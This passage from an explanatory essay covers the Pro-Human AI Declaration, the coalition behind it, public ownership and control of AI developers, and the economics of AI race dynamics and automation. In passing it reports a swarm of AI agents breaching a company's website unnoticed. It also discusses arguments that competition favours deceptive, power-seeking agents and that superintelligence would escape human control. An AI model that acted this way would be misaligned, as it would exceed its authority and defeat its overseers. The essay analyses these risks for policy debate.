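# Pro-human AI: proposals for democratic control and public ownership of advanced AI

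## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the coalition behind it

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is a statement of 33 principles for developing artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, released it on 4 March 2026 with support from labour unions, religious organisations, conservative broadcasters and progressive campaign groups. The coalition uses "pro-human AI" to mean AI that serves people under their control instead of replacing them, though opponents of its demands also claim the label. The principles range from labelling chatbots to a conditional ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual tasks. Many of the principles concern advanced AI more generally, which includes the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and those that developers expect to succeed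 them.

### The meeting in New Orleans

The coalition settled the text at a closed meeting in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 people attended and that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included union representatives, church leaders, organisers who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president, and allies of Donald Trump. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had sent the invitations, at least one of them after an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. Nguyen places the meeting in early January, but the Institute's page for participants, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives the dates as 26 to 28 January.

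Several earlier workshops produced a text for the New Orleans meeting to ratify, according to the Institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The Institute wrote the preamble. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but could not attend the meeting. According to Nguyen, every principle won the approval of at least 94 per cent of those present. That level of agreement is remarkable for such a mixed group, although the Institute had chosen guests who were already worried about AI.

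The Future of Life Institute had also chosen to leave the industry out. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because she had watched corporate interests dominate the discussion at other conferences through their size and funding. The exclusion seems to have applied to the big developers but not to every AI firm, since the Institute listed the chief executives of two small AI companies among the participants. Still, it was a break with the Institute's past. In 2017 the Institute gathered more than 100 technologists at Asilomar in California to write 23 principles for beneficial AI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who now run OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, all endorsed them. Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder and the Institute's chief executive, told Nguyen that the US government had been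 the only body able to restrain such companies and was now backing them.

An earlier appeal to the industry also had little effect. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes the Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked laboratories to pause their most advanced training for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk, who later founded his own AI laboratory.

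### Who has signed

By early December 2026, 313 organisations and 908 individuals had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer group Public Citizen. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute also signed and added a supplementary statement. The AFL-CIO itself, the largest US union federation, was at first wrongly named as the signatory, and this was later corrected. The individuals include Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

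Industry was excluded only from the drafting, and Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, has since signed the Declaration. In *Microsoft AI chief*, an interview with Herrera (2026), he called for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, which in his view would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. His signature can be read as a sign of the Declaration's reach or of how little signing commits anyone to do. The wording allows for the second reading, since signatories "agree with the spirit of" the principles and do not promise to support any particular bill.

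The declaration also has financial backing. In February the Institute began Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina with a budget of up to $8 million. As a charity, the Institute is not allowed to campaign for candidates. AFP reported that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss its work as "AI doomerism" and argue that it will slow innovation and give China the lead.

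### What the principles demand

The Declaration groups its 33 principles under five themes: human control over AI, the danger of concentrated power, the protection of human experience, the protection of people's agency and liberty, and the responsibility and accountability of AI companies. Some early reports, including AFP's, give the total as 34, probably because the version on the participants' page lists the principle "Capability Honesty" under two headings. The quotations below come from that version.

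The theme of control opens with the sentence "Humanity must remain in control." People should decide whether and how to hand decisions to AI systems, and they should have both the "authority and capacity" to understand and override those systems. A legal right to overrule a system is of little use to an operator who cannot follow what it is doing. The declaration requires powerful systems to have an off-switch that works promptly, and it bars companies from designing systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Where it is not obvious that people can control a highly autonomous system, an independent body should review it before anyone develops it, and should have the power to refuse permission. A separate principle prohibits superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely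 and "strong public buy-in". The text does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

On concentration of power, the signatories oppose AI monopolies, exemptions from oversight and government bailouts for AI companies. They want AI development to solve real problems, and they reject any course that would irreversibly narrow humanity's future options. Two further principles under this heading matter most for ownership. "Shared Prosperity" states that the "benefits and economic prosperity created by AI should be shared broadly." "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions" states that decisions about how AI transforms work, society and civic life "require democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". This rules out such decisions by a president acting alone as well as by a chief executive.

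The accountability principles are the part of the document closest to draft law. A company could not use AI as a "liability shield" to escape responsibility for decisions made by a machine. Developers and deployers would be legally liable for defects, for misrepresenting what their systems can do and for inadequate safety controls, and the time limits for suing would allow for harms that emerge slowly. Executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties. It should be possible to find out why an accident happened and who was responsible. An AI system that does the work of a doctor, lawyer, therapist or financial adviser would have to meet the professional duties that bind a human in the same job, including obtaining informed consent and disclosing conflicts of interest. The signatories also want to keep AI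 companies from gaining undue influence over the rules that govern them. This danger is usually called capture, the takeover of a public body by the industry or politicians it is meant to check.

The remaining two themes deal mostly with daily life. AI should not replace family, friendship or faith communities, and companies should not exploit children's emotional attachment to chatbots. Chatbots should be tested before release, as drugs are, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. They should identify themselves as artificial, and companies should label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. Other principles rule out legal personhood for AI, designs that foster compulsive use, and the exploitation of data about users' mental or emotional states. People should be able to see, correct and delete their personal data, even if a company has used it for training.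 AI should not curtail freedom of speech, religion or association, and it should strengthen its users' abilities rather than let them decline.

### Control rights, income rights and legal duties

These demands and the rival proposals call for different kinds of public power over AI companies. Control rights are the power to decide what a company does, through votes, board seats or vetoes. Income rights are a claim on its profits or value, with or without a say in its decisions. Legal duties are requirements that the law places on a company, whoever owns it. An ordinary voting share combines control and income rights, which is perhaps why people often speak of "ownership" as one thing, but the public can have any one of the three without the others.

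A hypothetical company called Larkfield builds advanced AI, makes a profit of $20 billion in one year and pays $8 billion of it to shareholders as dividends. If Congress had moved half of Larkfield's stock into a public fund as non-voting shares, the fund would collect $4 billion, or about $12 for each of some 340 million US residents. The public would have an income right, but the fund could not stop Larkfield's board from building a system that replaces the country's bookkeepers. The board could also pay no dividend the next year and spend the money on data centres. The fund's stake might still gain value, but nobody would receive a payment.

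Suppose instead that there is no fund, and Congress gives a public body one special share in Larkfield. The share pays nothing, but it lets the body appoint most of the company's directors and veto any new system. Through that body, citizens could halt the bookkeeping project or insist on a version that helps bookkeepers do their work. Citizens would have control, but all the dividends would go to private investors.

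Or suppose that Congress leaves Larkfield's shares and board alone and instead passes a law requiring the company to test its systems before release and compensate anyone they injure. Its executives can go to prison for gross violations. Courts and regulators can enforce this law, but if the bookkeeping system passes its tests and causes no legal injury, Larkfield can still sell it, even if bookkeepers lose their jobs and investors keep the gains.

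The three can also conflict. A government that relies on Larkfield's dividends has a reason to be lenient about duties that would reduce them. A public majority on the board might approve risks that an independent regulator would have refused. Assessing a proposal to give the public "a stake in AI" therefore requires asking which kind of stake it offers and how it affects the other two.

By this measure the Declaration mainly sets out duties. They make up the whole accountability theme and most of the rules on children, labelling and privacy. The Declaration also demands democratic control over society's large decisions, but not inside the company, so a legislature, a regulator or a referendum could satisfy that demand without anyone from the public sitting on a board. "Shared Prosperity" points towards income but does not specify a right to it. Higher wages, lower prices, taxes and cash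 payments would all count as sharing.

The signatories do not ask for public ownership, though they were almost certainly aware of the idea. *Keep the Future Human*, an account of the meeting by Richardson, the communications director of one of the signatory organisations, describes a discussion that compared the dominant platforms to feudal manor houses, with most people receiving the bare minimum while immense value accumulates at the top. The participants' page lists a representative of Public AI, an organisation that works on AI as a public utility. It also lists staff of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that is unlikely to favour state shareholdings. Leaving ownership out probably made it easier for such a broad group to agree.

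Ekō, a campaign group that signed the Declaration, is running a petition for it under the title *Pro Human Declaration* and hopes to collect a million signatures. In the petition, Ekō argues that because AI was built on collective human knowledge, "It belongs to all of us". The Declaration itself contains no such claim about ownership. Sanders has proposed a bill that would write a claim of this kind into law by moving half of the leading AI companies' stock into a public fund.

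### Who owns and governs the leading developers

Control and income are already separate in the companies that these proposals target. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of US company, and both are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law requires their directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. These people, often called stakeholders, include workers, users and citizens, whether or not they own shares. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests, so a user or dismissed worker without shares has no standing. The stockholders who sue must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

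The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them, though it held only about 26 per cent of the company's stock when OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's legal purpose is charitable and state attorneys general supervise it, but citizens do not elect its board.

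Anthropic's founders, employees and investors, including Amazon and Google, own its stock. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors, and by design it will eventually elect a majority of them. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. In 2026 Anthropic turned to the stock market for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. The Future of Life Institute headlined its 5 November newsletter "What Anthropic's IPO reveals". An IPO makes a company "public" only in the sense that people who can afford the shares may buy them, with whatever votes the company attaches.

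Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent company, owns all of Google DeepMind, so outsiders cannot buy shares in DeepMind itself. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, not a public benefit corporation. It has three classes of shares, with one vote, ten votes and no votes per share. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the ten-vote shares, which gives them a majority of the votes with a far smaller part of the equity. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that benefits the country's whole population, owns Alphabet shares. Norwegians therefore have an indirect right to income from one of the leading AI developers but almost no control over it.

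### The Pro-Human Assembly

Six months after the Declaration, the coalition met in public at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event held by the Future of Life Institute in Washington on 15 September 2026. Several hundred people came, according to a New York Times estimate cited in *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Sanders and Bannon were the main attraction. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) lists other announced speakers, including the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar, Weingarten, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, Salvatore Cordileone, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. The list also included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) describes a programme as broad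 as the Declaration, with a panel on children's safety at which two parents spoke of their children's deaths, a session with the actress Ashley Judd on bias against women, and talks on automated weapons and superintelligence.

The timing was good for the organisers, because days before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay promising to rein in work on the most advanced systems, and Altman and Musk had endorsed it. Amodei's two main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents breached the website of the company Hugging Face without anyone noticing. Trump responded by calling existential fears about AI "a hoax". NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026) reported that the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, was open to some guardrails but thought companies,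 not Congress, should police safety, and that he told CNN a moratorium would let China overtake the United States.

Sanders and Bannon both warned of potentially catastrophic risks from AI, wanted much tougher restrictions, and attacked the power of a few billionaires, whom they blamed for the danger. Sanders's complaint was about control. He objected that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made nearly all the decisions about AI. Bannon's was at least partly about income. He accused the companies' chiefs of wanting the public to bear the risks, including through bailouts, while "they want to keep all the upside". Neither man was satisfied with the companies' promise to slow down, which Sanders called a start, "but it's not enough".

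Sanders and Bannon disagreed over China. Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, at a summit the following week, that would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home, and to cut off China's supply of American chips, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). It is hard to see how a government could do both at once, because a treaty needs China's cooperation and a technology blockade treats China as an adversary that the United States must outcompete. Johnson used much the same premise to argue against a moratorium.

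They also differed on method. Sanders wanted Congress to act, and he and Casar were about to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Bannon thought legislation would take too long and said, "This is going to have to be executive action." He had a point about speed, since the House was due to leave Washington that Thursday until after the November elections, and Shepard and Birnbaum rated the chances of any bill passing before the end of the year as slim. But an executive order cannot create new crimes, so the criminal penalties that Bannon endorsed when he signed the Declaration would need a statute from Congress or the states. A slowdown imposed by a president without a vote would also be hard to reconcile with the principle against "government decree". In any case, the president Bannon hoped to persuade had just rejected new federal guardrails. The Assembly's cause did gain a supporter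 in the Senate a day later, when, Stan reported, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren endorsed a pause on advanced AI.

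## How competition is said to push AI towards replacing people

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opens with a warning about a "race to replace", in which AI replaces first creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then people in most jobs and decision-making roles. Few people say they want this outcome. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, has given the campaign's fullest explanation of why companies pursue it anyway, first in *Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 essay that shares its title with Richardson's account of the New Orleans meeting, and again in *A Better Path for AI*, an essay series of May 2026. He argues that the industry is caught in a race dynamic, in which each developer takes risks it would otherwise avoid because it expects rivals to get ahead.

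### Attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence

Aguirre distinguishes four races. He discussed them in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode released the same month as the series.

Social media companies have competed for about twenty years for users' attention, which they can sell to advertisers. Chatbot makers have now joined them. OpenAI, for example, began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Much of the harm from this competition falls on people who don't use the products. Aguirre writes that the market gives companies no natural reason to prevent mass surveillance or damage to political debate, since others suffer the harm. He thinks social media has already shown this and that AI will make the problem much worse.

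Companies that sell companion apps and general chatbots also compete for users' emotional attachment. A user who feels close to a chatbot comes back every day and keeps paying. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Companion Piece*, expects companies to choose the version that brings the most engagement and profit, and users to end up with it by default. He writes that giving a chatbot memory of past conversations makes it more useful to users but also more likely to flatter them. A company whose chatbot encouraged lonely users to see their friends would probably lose revenue to one whose chatbot kept them talking. This competition harms users and their families, and children are most at risk.

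AI developers compete to sell systems that can do whole jobs, and employers compete to cut costs by using them. Aguirre estimates that developers could earn trillions of dollars a year, because wages are a substantial part of the roughly $100 trillion world economy. He notes that OpenAI defines its goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The start-up investor Y Combinator has openly asked founders to build AI agents that "automate the work entirely".

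He argues that developers prefer replacing workers to helping them because they can charge more for it. Suppose a bookkeeper costs an employer $50,000 a year. A tool that makes her 10 per cent faster saves about $5,000, so the employer will pay no more than that. A system that does her whole job is worth up to $50,000. But a tool that lets one bookkeeper do the work of two is worth just as much if clients want the extra work. Replacement is therefore more profitable mainly where demand is limited or where the person is the bottleneck.

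Once some employers automate, others feel they have to follow. Aguirre's early examples are students who use AI because their classmates do, and artists who use it because others would undercut their rates. He expects chief executives and military commanders to hand over decisions later because their rivals' AI advisers are faster, until humans only click "yes, go ahead". *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives an evolutionary version of the argument, in which companies and governments adopt whichever AI agents work best against their rivals, and those agents tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. Workers lose income first and could then lose political leverage.

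States compete alongside companies in the race for superintelligence. The official reasons are economic growth and science, with hopes of curing disease, slowing ageing and developing fusion power. Aguirre thinks the underlying motive is power, since each competitor believes that intelligence brings power and that it would be the best one to hold that power. Military leaders fear that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage nobody could overcome. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If such a programme went wrong, everyone would suffer the consequences, including people in countries with no AI industry.

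Some of the four races would be harder to stop than others. A national law on chatbot design binds every company selling in that country, so none of them loses customers by obeying it, but no national law can bind every company racing to build superintelligence. Aguirre's remedies reflect this difference. The launch text for *A Better Path for AI* (reposted on the blog of Donline, 2026, a signatory of the Declaration) calls for liability rules that favour controllable products, oversight that tightens as systems become more capable, and limits on computing power to prevent superintelligence. It also argues for Tool AI, meaning AI built for set purposes and kept under human direction.

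### Why nobody stops first

Aguirre sees four ways for the superintelligence race to end. Governments could stop it, by agreement or by force. One competitor could win, but it would then have to prevent all the others from catching up, and he cannot see how it would do so without war. The competitors could destroy each other's capacity to continue by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories. Or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time, having built it in the fastest and least controlled way, in which case, he writes, the winner is AI. He would want only the first ending, and the race makes it hard to reach because people answer any proposal to slow down by saying that "they" will rush ahead.

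The list omits an ending in which progress stalls or investors lose patience, though neither looked likely in 2026. It also barely covers partial restraint of the kind that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed that September, which will test whether rivals can slow down together without a government forcing them.

### A model of safety and speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models the same worry using simple game theory. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, there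 is a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level depends on enmity and on its lead over the runner-up, D:

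s = D/e, up to a maximum of 1.

To win, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), the chance of a safe outcome multiplied by what a rival's success is worth to it. The two payoffs are equal when s = D/e, so if the leader took any more care than that, the runner-up would undercut it.

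With a lead of D = 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster | Runner-up's payoff from undercutting | Runner-up's payoff from letting the leader win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 0.7 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |

The leader has the same technology and the same lead in all three rows. Only the hostility between the teams changes, and reducing it cuts the chance of disaster from 70 per cent to zero. This helps the campaigners' case, because hostility is easier to change than the technology. The paper's suggestions include building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

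In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, information can make the race more dangerous. The model draws each team's capability at random between zero and an upper limit. For two teams with full enmity and an upper limit of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both, because teams that know they are nearly level can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither capability, but it is sometimes highest when each knows only its own. If the upper limit and enmity are both 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent with no information, 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, and 67 per cent when each knows both.

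This complicates calls for openness such as Mustafa Suleyman's. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo goes further, wanting companies to be transparent about everything except model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some reason to prefer that companies share information with a regulator rather than with rivals. But Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder trust, and companies can hardly keep an agreement to slow down if they cannot see what the others are doing.

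The risk also depends on the number of teams. With full enmity, an upper limit of 2 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 per cent. Extra teams also increase the risk when capabilities are public. They can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. The paper's main advice is to encourage groups to merge, which is hard to reconcile with the Declaration's opposition to AI monopolies. A campaign that wants both less racing and less concentration needs a way to restrain several competitors at once.

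The model is probably too gloomy, because real companies break many of its assumptions. They do not run a single race with one winner, and they earn money from every AI system they release along the way. They do not all dislike each other equally, and they can watch and respond to what their rivals do over many years. Safety also does more than slow them down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, one reader suggested that developers might need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to work well in the real world, and another pointed out that the model has no government regulator.

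Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas an overconfident company would take more than it realised. It leaves out the public, so damage to bystanders doesn't affect any team's choices. It also assumes that a team that takes full precautions is certain to succeed, which Aguirre thinks is false for superintelligence. The formula s = D/e shows that teams can choose a high chance of disaster even when they all want to avoid it, but these assumptions make it unsuitable as an estimate for any real laboratory.

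### Whether there is anything to win

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent AI would take power away from its builders instead of giving them more. He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that such control is essentially unattainable for superintelligence, for three reasons. Controllers would be in a contest against something faster and more strategic than they are. Even a well-meaning system would be too fast and complex for anyone to direct. And competition pushes the companies building it to hand over decisions and skimp on the controls.

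His analogy for the second reason is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. For each five-day week she works, her staff work 250 days, about a working year. She may still hold the title and sign the documents, but by the time she has understood one decision, the company has made thousands more. In the 2025 essay, Aguirre also appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory. In his rough paraphrase, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has ways to vary. He acknowledges that the formal results fall short of a mathematical proof, and that formally verified systems, developed slowly and with extreme care, might in theory be controllable.

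If he is right, the first company or country to build superintelligence would soon lose control of it, and the US government and the Chinese Communist Party would lose control of their countries. Winning the race would only determine who released the superintelligence. A developer that fully believed this would have no reason to want to finish first. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses economic theory to reach a similar result. Under its assumptions, even a superintelligent AI with a single fixed goal would decline to switch on a second AI built to accumulate power, because the first would face the same control problem that people do.

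Partly believing that superintelligence can't be controlled does much less to stop a developer from racing. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of controlling a superintelligence at 20 per cent and its rival's at 10 per cent. It would much rather that nobody built one. But if it expects the rival to go ahead anyway, it will still try to build one first, because 20 per cent is better than 10. Aguirre has to persuade developers that the chance of control is close to zero for everyone. If one developer accepts this and its rival does not, the first has no reason to race and a strong reason to stop the rival, by treaty or by sabotage. Even a fully convinced developer can keep making money from weaker systems, up to the last one it thinks it can control, though nobody knows where that point lies.

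Developers who reject the argument are back in the situation that Armstrong and colleagues describe. They expect to control what they build, they think the prize is enormous, and how careful they are depends on how close their rivals are and how much they dislike them. Some people outside the industry also reject the argument. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often do not end up conquering others, and that AGI with its own goals would be more likely to cooperate with people or avoid them than to subjugate them. That is a reason to be less afraid, but an AI that cooperates with people on terms it has negotiated is still outside the control of the company that hoped to own it.

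### Acemoglu's case that firms automate too much

Competition could push firms to replace too many workers even if nobody builds superintelligence. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has long argued that American firms automate more than is good for the economy, and that the tax system is one of the main causes. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. They put the rate on equipment and software at about 10 per cent in the 2010s and about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts.

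Taxes can make it profitable to replace a worker even when doing so wastes resources. If a job costs an employer $100, including $30 in tax, and software can do it for $95, including $5 in tax, the firm saves $5 by switching. But the software uses $90 of resources to do work the employee would have done for $70, and the government loses $25 in revenue. A firm that kept the employee out of public spirit would have higher costs than competitors that switched. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that moving from the US tax system of the 2010s to the best possible one would raise employment by about 4 per cent. In 2025 Congress instead favoured equipment over labour by making permanent a rule, then being phased out, that lets firms deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year.

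The tax bias matters most when the technology is only slightly better than the worker. Automation always takes some tasks away from people, but if it also makes production much cheaper, customers have money to spend on other things, which creates demand for labour elsewhere. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for those that displace workers without making anyone much richer, such as self-checkout machines and automated telephone lines. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu expected the gains from AI to be fairly modest as well. He estimated that within ten years firms would profitably use it for about 4.6 per cent of tasks and save roughly 15 per cent of the cost of those tasks, giving a total productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade.

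That estimate relied on experiments with early chatbots and left out whatever AI might add to science. The agents of 2026 can complete work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so its figures for the share of tasks and the savings now look too low. This weakens one part of Acemoglu's argument, but not the part about taxes. His argument also can't simply be combined with Aguirre's, because Acemoglu worries about AI that is too mediocre to make up for the jobs it destroys, while Aguirre worries about AI so good that displaced workers have no other work to move into.

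The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. The falls were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, as the campaigners would predict. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. Both studies mostly cover a period before AI agents could work on their own for long.

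US employers announced 108,435 job cuts in January 2026, the highest figure for any January since 2009, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. They gave AI as the reason for 7,624 of them, or about 7 per cent. They also announced plans to hire only 5,306 people, the fewest for any January since the firm's records began in 2009. The count of cuts attributed to AI may be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which sounds better to investors than falling sales, or too low, because it leaves out firms that stop recruiting juniors. The hiring figures may be more worrying, but high interest rates or uncertainty about tariffs could also explain them. None of these figures shows that firms have automated too much in Acemoglu's sense, which depends on whether the gains from automation exceed its full costs.

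### Objections and replies

Economists usually count competition as a protection for the public because it lowers prices, lets small businesses afford what only banks could buy before, and stops any single company from setting the terms. Aguirre grants nearly all of this in a note to his essay. He lists lower costs, innovation, a variety of approaches, protection from monopoly and rivals' oversight of each other, and says only that for AGI these benefits must be weighed against the pressure to cut back on safety. He also denies that his proposals would end competition. He expects Tool AI to be an enormous industry, with companies working to make smaller systems better and more specialised, and plenty of room for start-ups. This reply is strongest for attention, attachment and superintelligence, where rules could forbid the most harmful ways to compete. It is weaker for automation, because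 falling prices help customers but also make it cheaper to replace the people who serve them, and a highly specialised tool can replace a bookkeeper as well as a general one can.

Other critics claim the word "pro-human" for themselves. Siefring, in *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the most pro-human societies have been those that adopted new tools, such as printing, electricity and antibiotics, and governed them wisely. He points to earlier detection of disease and to AI tutors for children whose parents could never afford a private tutor. Siefring is a senior fellow at Alliance for the Future, a Washington non-profit formed to oppose what it calls panic about AI. Its board includes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In its manifesto, the Alliance blames decades of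 stagnation for America's worst problems, including the loss of the American dream for ordinary people. In *The Case for Human Centered Acceleration*, the Alliance credits technological progress with longer lives, less poverty and more freedom. On this view, delay also harms people, because a cure that arrives five years late cannot help the patients who died in the meantime.

Siefring and the campaigners agree more than their shared label suggests. He wants safeguards where risks are "credible and serious" and tutoring software that complements teachers, and nearly all of his examples would count as Tool AI. Aguirre replies that such tools can deliver most of what people hope for from AGI, including faster medical research, without the danger. They disagree about systems that act on their own across many fields. Siefring is confident that people can govern the tools they create, but a printing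 press does not make decisions, so his history offers little guidance about such systems. Aguirre has not shown that tools would produce cures as quickly as autonomous systems would. If they would not, a slowdown would mean the deaths of people whom faster cures could have saved, and Aguirre acknowledges in his essay the question of whether getting those cures sooner is worth the risk.

Talk of a race may also help to cause one. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, raises the possibility that a warning such as "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" gets shortened to "Superintelligence is coming" as it spreads. The shorter message would excite investors and entrepreneurs and speed up the development that the speaker wanted to slow down. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport argues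 that people who believe humanity's fate rests on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. He also thinks the laboratories' hopes for self-improving AI are recycled futurism. That view looks harder to maintain now that Amodei has cited AI's growing ability to improve itself as a reason to slow down, but Newport's argument about the race does not depend on it.

Campaigners respond by trying to change how companies and states see the race. Aguirre wants them to see it as a suicide race that nobody can win. He attacks the claims that superintelligence is inevitable or that a country must build it to protect its interests, and says these claims leave people feeling powerless. He cites the end of the Cold War as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union came to realise that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered attack disastrous for the attacker, and large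 arms reductions followed. However, an investor can easily accept Aguirre's message that superintelligence is near and powerful while ignoring his warning that nobody would control it.

Politicians most often object that China will not stop. Mike Johnson used this argument against a moratorium, and Steve Bannon's wish to cut China off from American chips rests on a similar distrust. Aguirre replies that China's leaders have as much to lose as anyone, since a party that has spent decades securing its power has no interest in handing it to a machine. He argues that both governments would first have to decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence, and an agreement with strong verification would then assure each that the other was complying. He expects limits on training compute to be easier to check because few companies make advanced chips. Kokotajlo's group also wants a "verified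 slowdown" between the United States and China. Axios reported that under this plan, companies in several countries would advance slowly and openly instead of racing in secret.

This is a good answer to the claim that China could never have a reason to stop, but it is less convincing to someone who doubts that Chinese or American leaders accept the argument of *Control Inversion*. A government that expects to control superintelligence has a strong reason to cheat. Some strategists would therefore rely on threats. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which each power would watch for a rival's superintelligence project and be ready to disable it, for instance with cyberattacks on its data centres. The proposal does not require the powers to trust each other or share a theory of AI. But Aguirre expects such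 attacks to escalate, because each side would believe its survival was at stake.

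## Why people could lose political power when their work is not needed

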